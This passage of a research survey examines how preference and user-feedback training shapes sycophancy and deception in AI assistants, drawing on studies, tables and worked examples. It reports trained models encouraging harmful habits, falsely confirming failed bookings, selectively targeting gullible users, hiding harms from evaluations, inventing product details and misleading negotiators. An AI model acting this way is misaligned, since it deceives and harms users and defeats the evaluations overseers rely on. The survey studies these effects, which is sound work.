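| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

These figures describe an idealised optimum. Actual training uses limited data and may stop well short of it, so the figures are more useful for showing the direction of an effect than for predicting its size.

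The last column also implies that the assistant responds unevenly to changes in opinion. When judges are almost evenly divided, a small change can reverse its behaviour. If support for flattery rises from 45% to 55%, flattering replies rise from 12% to 88%. But if the minority who want bluntness doubles from 20% to 40% of judges, fewer than two replies in a hundred will still be blunt.

The starting model matters too. If it had flattered in only 1% of its replies, the same judges and a β of 0.1 would raise that to about 37%, rather than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore strongly influences how much a majority of judges can change the model's behavior.

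Amplifying the majority is useful when there is a correct answer. If 60% of judges recognise the right solution to a sum, an assistant that gives it 98% of the time is better than one that makes errors as often as they do. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues point out that nobody would want a model to repeat a misconception in half its answers because half of people believe it. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree about 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons they used for training, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. But the judges of the poem may disagree because they want different things, in which case nearly all the replies will suit the majority.

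Two groups have proposed ways to preserve the minority's share. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, so developers can control how varied the answers are separately from how close they stay to the starting model. One setting reproduces the judges' split, though they got the best results between that setting and standard training. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also adjusts the penalty to match the judges' preferences, but recommends this only for prompts with no single correct answer.

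Suppose 60% of users prefer flattery and 40% prefer bluntness. A developer competing for approval has little incentive to make its assistant choose between the two at random. An assistant that always flatters gives 60% of users the reply they prefer. One that flatters a random 60% of the time gives only 52% of users the reply they prefer, because some users in both groups get the wrong one (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). The developer would do better to find out which users want bluntness.

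### What comparisons leave out when users differ

Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for recipes, and 15 of them have a food allergy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a long answer that lists allergens is worth 1 to those 15, and a short answer without the list is worth 0. The other 85 find the list a slight nuisance, so the short answer is worth 0.1 to them and the long one 0. Always giving the long answer would produce 15 points of value, while always giving the short one would produce 8.5.

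Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analysed populations like this one in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user compares answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but with personal values in place of a common reward. A number, here called s, sets how reliably people's choices follow their values. If s is 5, a user with an allergy picks the long answer 99% of the time, and each of the others picks the short one 62% of the time. Over the whole group, the short answer wins 53% of comparisons.

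The less valuable answer wins because a strong preference can't raise the probability of a choice above 100%. The allergic users care ten times as much as the others, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split. RLHF then fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues describe this model as the preferences of a "mythical user". If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, it would give the short answer about 77% of the time after training.

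Distortion is the best average value an assistant could have achieved divided by the average value it actually delivers, in the worst possible population. In the recipe example, always giving the short answer yields a ratio of 15 to 8.5, or about 1.8. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

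At s = 5 this is about 2.5. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. The proof constructs populations in which every comparison splits evenly, even though a small minority values one answer far more than anyone values the others. It is then impossible to tell from the data which answer the minority needs.

RLHF performs worse than this limit. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion at s = 5 is above 2.5 and at most about 6.4. If the assistant has to stay close to the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially with s. The reward model best fits the pairs that judges saw most often, so if most comparisons involve an answer the assistant can hardly ever give, the scores of the answers it can give may be badly wrong. Gölz and colleagues show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee.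 It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

These results describe the worst case, and actual losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured value with ratings they had held back. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 when everyone received the same mix of coffees, chosen by Nash learning, and 1.08 when the method could take group membership into account.

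Coffee preferences are simpler than what people want from an assistant, but the comparison shows why information about users is useful. For example, an assistant that remembers a user's allergy can give that user a long answer and everyone else a short one.

Competition can also make the comparisons less representative. Suppose ten of the 15 allergic users move to a rival. Among the 90 users who remain, the short answer wins 59% of comparisons instead of 53%, and at β = 0.1 the assistant gives it about 97% of the time instead of 77%. The five allergic users who stayed now have even less influence, though the ten who left may be better off if the rival trains on their judgements.

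### Who does the judging

All these formulas work in the same way whoever compares the answers, so the developer's choice of judges largely determines whose preferences count.

| Source of judgements | Whose preferences it reflects | How competition for users reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | The raters', within the developer's guidelines | When the developer changes the guidelines or the raters |
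| Users' reactions, such as thumbs | Those of the few users who react | Directly, although users who leave stop reacting |
| Live A/B tests | Those of users in the test, as far as their behaviour reveals them | Most directly, since a test can measure continued use |
| AI judges with written principles | Those of the people who wrote the principles and trained the judge | When the developer rewrites the principles or changes the judge |

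A developer can instruct paid raters to check facts and mark down flattery. But the raters don't have to live with the advice they approve, and they may value different things from the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, give this as a reason to train on signals from actual users. They work at Meta and tried this on its assistant, Meta AI.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers users would mark with a heart emoji, called a Love Reaction. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so collecting 100,000 different messages with hearts would take roughly 100 million messages. A developer with a large user base therefore has an advantage in this kind of training. The hearts came disproportionately from certain conversations, such as those about bonding with the AI, recommendations and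 personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were correlated with retention. After adjusting for first-day usage, users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of remaining active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation between users doesn't show that training an assistant to collect more hearts would keep more people. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. Developers therefore can't train on retention, which competition ultimately rewards, as easily as on quick reactions.

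They then combined this reward with helpfulness and safety scores based on paid annotators' judgements. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and tripling the weight increased them by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Helpfulness and safety scores from the researchers' own reward models fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The heart-based reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Under strong optimisation for hearts, the assistant began closing conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

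Each of these rewards encourages somewhat different behavior, and the developer decides how much weight each one gets. A company worried about losing users can give their reactions more weight without changing anything else. OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

**Live A/B tests** compare versions of an assistant on random groups of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests on a small number of users that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI runs these tests on a nearly finished model to help decide whether to release it. They can still shape behaviour over time, because a developer that repeatedly releases the version users like best selects for the qualities that made users prefer it.

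A reward model can also replace some of these tests. Across ten versions of Meta AI, the average score from the heart-based reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when people used each version. Han and colleagues suggest blocking versions that score badly and checking facts and safety separately. Competition for approval could then influence which models developers release, even if those models were never trained on users' reactions.

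A language model can also compare answers, using a written set of principles. This keeps individual users' tastes from shaping training directly, but the developer still writes the principles and chooses the judge, and a judge trained on human comparisons may have learned the same tastes. For programming and mathematics, the developer can avoid using a judge by running the program or checking the proof.

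Commercial developers combine several of these sources. OpenAI's rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. Outsiders can't see how much weight each reward gets, so they can't tell how much the threat of losing users affects training.

### Whether preferences are to blame for sycophancy

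Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference-based fine-tuning. They argue that judges favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and training exaggerates it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions under which this happens.

One analysis uses prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and compares pairs of answers, one agreeing with the belief and the other correcting it. For each pair, it takes the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing answer, then averages over all pairs. If judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and this average is positive, the reward model will score agreement higher on average, and mild optimisation will make the assistant agree more often. Strong preferences weigh heavily in the average, so one pair in which 99% of judges choose the correction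 outweighs eleven in which 60% choose agreement.

To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts, and correction on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

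In the poem example, the developer could restore the starting model's even split by subtracting 0.405 from the flattering reply's reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty is the smallest change to training that prevents an increase in sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and an assistant may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer. Someone who holds a false belief may choose the reply that confirms it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. Users who give a thumbs up or down are judging answers to their own prompts. If the conjecture is right, moving from paid raters to users would bring training closer to what users want but also make assistants more sycophantic.

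In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference stage is the main source of sycophancy. They used three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Three tests measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice. The table gives sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning and after the preference stage.

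| Model | Abandons a correct answer | Agrees with opinions | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after the preference stage. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in another four. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's final stage, which instead rewards answers that a program can check. During that stage, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

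Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage. However, the preference data also pushed towards sycophancy, since the answers that judges chose scored higher on average than the ones they rejected in all three models.

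The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues found that optimisation raises sycophancy on some prompts and lowers it on others, so an average over both kinds of prompt could easily show little change. They also found one model more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in four of their nine comparisons.

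These three models learned to validate people from supervised fine-tuning examples that their developers chose, before any judge compared two answers, so users' preferences aren't to blame for most of the models' sycophancy. A developer can't excuse a flattering assistant by saying that users asked for it if the assistant was nearly as flattering before users' ratings were used in training.

Commercial assistants may differ from the three open models, which learned from fixed, published datasets and were not under pressure to keep users. A company that trains on live reactions collects new judgements after every update, often from the people who wrote the prompts, and can give those judgements more weight when it is losing users. The three models are also small by current standards, and Yang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

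Preferences may also have entered the open models earlier than the stage-by-stage scores suggest. Commercial models wrote a large share of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those models had already gone through preference-based training. Some of the sycophancy at the supervised stage could therefore have come from the judges of another company's assistant. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence because commercial developers don't publish their training data. Researchers outside these companies can't experiment on real customers either, so they have trained models on the approval of simulated users.

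## Experiments that train models to win approval or customers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on user ratings from four kinds of conversation, with language models playing the users.

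| Conversation | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants encouragement in a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Asks for a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
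| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

The simulated users rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from single approved or rejected answers rather than from pairs of answers, as direct preference optimisation does. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. A developer that releases an assistant, collects users' ratings and retrains on them follows much the same cycle.

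Harmful replies became common within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users like such replies, and parts of the set-up are artificial. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take the harmful advice go on to enjoy the results. The experiment therefore can't show how often real people reward bad advice. It does show that if users rate bad advice highly, a simple training method can quickly teach a model to give it, overriding earlier safety training. In the booking conversations, even users who aren't gullible would probably rate a confirmation above an apology if they couldn't see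 the error.

### Singling out receptive users

Most people who ask for help with gambling would probably disapprove of an assistant that encouraged them to gamble. In a further test, the researchers made only some of the users in the therapy-style conversations receptive to encouragement. Each user had a short profile, which described receptive users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were receptive, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

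This works only if the model can distinguish between users. Suppose receptive users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. Encouragement then has the higher expected rating only if the user's chance of being receptive is above 6/11, or about 55%. If 2% of users are receptive and the model has no information about which ones, it gets the highest average rating by giving everyone sound advice. A clue must be about 59 times as common among receptive users as among others to raise the chance from 2% to 55%.

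The profiles were clear enough for that. Other clues also worked, at least when half the users were receptive, because a much weaker clue is then enough. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, all conversations opened identically, and the model had to work out who was receptive as it went along. It made more mistakes in this version, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with receptive users and 20% of those with others. An assistant that remembers its users could serve them better, but it could also learn from its memory which users give high ratings to harmful replies.

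The behaviour is hard to detect because standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity don't include the particular users who receive the harmful replies. These tests often showed little change even when every user had rewarded harmful replies during training. When only 2% of users had, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

The researchers also tried two remedies, one of which was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy-style conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores. A developer relying on those scores could easily conclude that it had fixed the problem.

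The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about reservations and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed it either, because when the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before its therapy-style replies, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

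### Training to win customers, votes and likes

Unlike Williams and colleagues, El and Zou (2025) had messages compete for an audience in *Moloch's Bargain*. A model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, short election speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the model to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. It wrote two messages about each item, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them and gave reasons.

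The researchers trained two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each by two methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the winning one and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback adds training to predict what each audience member thought of both messages. This lets the model learn which parts of a pitch people liked, as well as which pitch won.

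Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items. The table shows how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points, and the proportion of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Setting and problem | Model | Gain: rejection fine-tuning | Gain: text feedback | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
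|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
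| Social media, disinformation | Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The flagged share rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. The clearest increase was in Qwen's social-media posts, where training on text feedback nearly tripled disinformation. Repeated checks gave almost the same figures. In one case, an article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post said 80. Populist language in election speeches also rose, from about 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 24–25% for Llama.

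The sales results are much weaker. Misrepresentation rose most, by 57%, when Qwen's win rate barely changed. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.26 points had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise also comes entirely from one of GPT-4o's three checks of the pitches. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% of them, about 26 out of 1,024, both before and after training.

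Llama's social-media posts won more likes while containing less disinformation, so likes and disinformation don't have to rise together. El and Zou's test for disinformation is also narrow, since it only checks whether a message contains numbers that aren't in the source. It catches an invented death toll, but it misses falsehoods without numbers and flags true figures that the model learned in training.

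El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language rose by averages of 18% and 19%. Disinformation didn't change on average in election speeches, and on social media it rose in only one of the four combinations of model and method. Training to win therefore seems to increase some kinds of deception in some models, but the size of the increase depends heavily on who is judging.

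### How a model learns deception that nobody asked for

El and Zou's simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell which details were invented. In one example, the original description of a watch case didn't mention its material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone". If customers choose a pitch like that, training makes the model more likely to produce everything in it, including the false claim.

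If sales pitches containing lies win slightly more often than honest ones, training a model on the winners can make it lie more, even if nobody rewards lying as such. Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model writes two pitches for every product, about 2.4% of the winners will contain an invented detail. Training on the winners brings the model's rate close to 2.4%, and after ten rounds with the same advantage the rate would be about 11%.

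Invented details can become more common even if they don't help a pitch win, as long as lively pitches win and lively writing tends to contain more inventions. Further training might also make a model less careful, regardless of which pitches it imitates. El and Zou can't rule this out because they compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the increase came from the audience's choices.

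No direct replication of "Moloch's Bargain" seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest independent test is *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), in which language models haggled over groceries. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and in some versions one side didn't know the other's limit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as either buyer or seller, rewarding it only for getting a better price. GPT-5.2 then rated the trained model's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 2 means withholding information without lying.

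In the situations the models had trained for, the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the seller's by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's maximum, so the buyer would have been better off not buying. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the combined gains of buyer and seller fell by up to 14% of the total available.

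This supports the idea that a reward for success alone can make a model less honest. However, people expect some concealment when they haggle but not when they ask an assistant for advice. The trained model's messages also stayed bland, and the damage came mainly from the prices it insisted on.

Results were more mixed in an experiment with human participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that supervised training on persuasive examples made a misaligned model better at changing people's attitudes, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on preferences didn't make it more persuasive. The experiment wasn't preregistered, and it measured persuasion, not honesty. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that much of the sycophancy in three open models was present before the preference stage.

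### Whether the results apply to real assistants

**Simulated audiences.** El and Zou tested one of their trained models, a Llama model, on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions for 49 products and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This is impressively close to the simulated customers' 55.9%, given that those customers included a fictional character, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. However, the researchers' significance test treats all 925 answers as independent, although each participant gave about 24 of them.

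The result shows that the simulation predicted which pitches people would like. It does not show that people reward deception, because the model tested was the one whose misrepresentation rate had barely changed, and participants never received a product that could disappoint them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may penalise fabrications.

People may also be easier to influence than a six-point gain suggests. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose sponsored products 22.4%, 26.8% or 61.2% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

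**Small models.** Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviours in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are small by commercial standards. Larger models can mislead people without this training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in price negotiations. When one side knew the other's limit, the informed side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true", but the less informed side usually got the better price.

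More capable models aren't necessarily more honest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models running competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between the businesses as misaligned, mostly because of false claims, although the instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. A model's performance didn't predict how often it sent such emails.

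Neither study trained the large models to win approval or customers, so neither shows whether such training would make them worse. Meta's live test of training on heart emojis comes closer to testing this. Its side effects were milder than those in these experiments, but Meta combined hearts with other rewards, while the experiments rewarded only one kind of success. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests that the training may have contributed, but doesn't show that it was responsible.

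The simulated customers in "Moloch's Bargain" never come back, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models don't remember earlier negotiations. A real shop that advertised a plastic watch case as silicone would face returns and bad reviews. If a lie brought in an extra $1 of expected profit today, but a customer who discovered it took away future business worth $40, the lie would be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 2.5%. A customer will probably notice what a watch case is made of, but may never discover that an assistant's medical advice was unsound.

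Buyers can still be misled after dealing with the same seller repeatedly. In *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025), each buyer faced one seller for five rounds, and buyers were still willing to pay more for a lottery when the seller hid the odds or showed a selective sample of results. Experience can correct this only if buyers find out what they were actually offered. Li and colleagues' vending businesses dealt with each other for a simulated year, and a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. Such retaliation is different from the loss of business that might discourage deception.

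### Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

Ratings given straight after a conversation depend on how users expect things to turn out, so an assistant can raise them by making users too optimistic. For example, a traveller who has just read the assistant's confirmation of a booking would rate it much higher than one who has discovered at the airport that there is no booking. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after users learn the outcome.

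Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A language model predicts what the user will do and what will happen next, and the user, who may also be simulated, gives feedback after seeing the outcome. The prediction may be wrong, but the assistant can't make the predicted outcome better by exaggerating, because its claims about the product don't affect whether the product is suitable.

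The main test used a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products when the customer did not. A customer might need an 8K television. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable one was available for $800 scored 0.8.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama models on immediate feedback from simulated customers, satisfaction rose but the average score fell below zero. One model wrote that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the researchers trained models on hindsight feedback instead, both satisfaction and the average score rose. They then had 200 people shop using pre-written answers from a model trained on one type of feedback or the other.

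| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Training on shopping alone also slightly improved the model on other tests. On one benchmark its sycophancy rate fell from 68.5% to 66.7%, while training on immediate feedback raised it to 70.0%.

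The first row of the table matters most for competition. People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer looking only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the assistant that served users better. A rival offering the more honest assistant would gain customers only if people discovered the outcome, linked it to the advice and were willing to switch.

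Buyers in the experiment learned at once whether the product met their needs, so a bad purchase was unusually easy to discover. People who bought nothing received no further information, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase would escape a bad rating. Williams and colleagues' booking model did essentially this after the researchers filtered out its lies.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over a long time. Hindsight also helps less with credence attributes, which are hard to judge even after the fact, such as the soundness of much medical advice, than with attributes people can easily check, such as a television's resolution.

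## Whether users prefer flattering assistants

Competition rewards flattery only if it makes people more likely to return. Most of the experiments in the previous section used language models as customers, so they can't show whether flattery has this effect on real people. The results of two large experiments with human participants seem to conflict. In one, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side and were more willing to use it again. In the other, participants slightly preferred the less flattering of two chatbots.

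### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. An assistant can do this while disagreeing with what the user says. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the statement but still flatters the user.

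They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them.

On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it about 87% of the time on average, if the reported "48% higher" means percentage points, as it apparently does. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions they were shown, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

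The rates for general advice and harmful actions leave out replies that took no clear side. The median model explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, or 29%, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that 87% of all replies were flattering. Models still endorsed actions far more often than people did when the researchers counted the replies in other ways.

How assistants compare with people also depends on which people are used as the baseline. A critic questioned the study's human baseline in *Science*, where the study appeared. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that users treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. They accept that any single human baseline is therefore imperfect.

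The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict described on Reddit, where users had judged the author of the post to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

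The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the approving version. The scales have seven points, except the trust scale, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying its stated author (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
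| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

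Changing the presentation did little to protect people. A friendly tone had no detectable effect on how far a reply changed their judgement. People trusted a reply more and rated it more highly when told that a human, rather than an AI, had written it, but it influenced them no more. Participants described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. If people can't tell that a chatbot is flattering them, its impartiality is a credence attribute, meaning a quality they can't judge even after using the product, and a lack of it gives them no reason to leave.

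These results are good evidence that people prefer approval to condemnation, but weaker evidence that approval harms them. In the live chats, willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 after the approving chatbot and 4.9 after the disapproving one. Without a neutral comparison, it is unclear whether the approving chatbot made people less willing, the disapproving one made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

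The live chats also concerned ambiguous conflicts, and nobody judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. Participants said whether they would return to the chatbot after using only one version. They didn't choose between the two versions or have to go back to either.

### Help with decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who talked to nobody. About 1,500 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, and what a company would earn. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay. The researchers adapted the set from an earlier study, which kept them from picking decisions that suited a particular result.

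For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot was told to be friendly and brief, to imitate products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone experienced all three conditions on different decisions. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

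Even the baseline chatbot favoured the user's side. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. To test whether the chatbots strengthened these leanings, the researchers compared the average choices of people with opposite leanings. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely choices varied among people who didn't chat.

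| Condition | Considerations supporting the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | None raised | 1.03 |
| Baseline chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The baseline chatbot drew the groups together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected it to push people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot made no statistically significant difference compared with no chat.

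A chatbot can favour someone's view and still weaken it, because people have often already thought of the arguments for their own side. Suppose a participant is leaning towards taking on many paid counting tasks and has three reasons. The chatbot repeats all three, then adds that the work is tiring and will take longer than expected. Three of its five points support the participant's view, but the only two new ones are objections.

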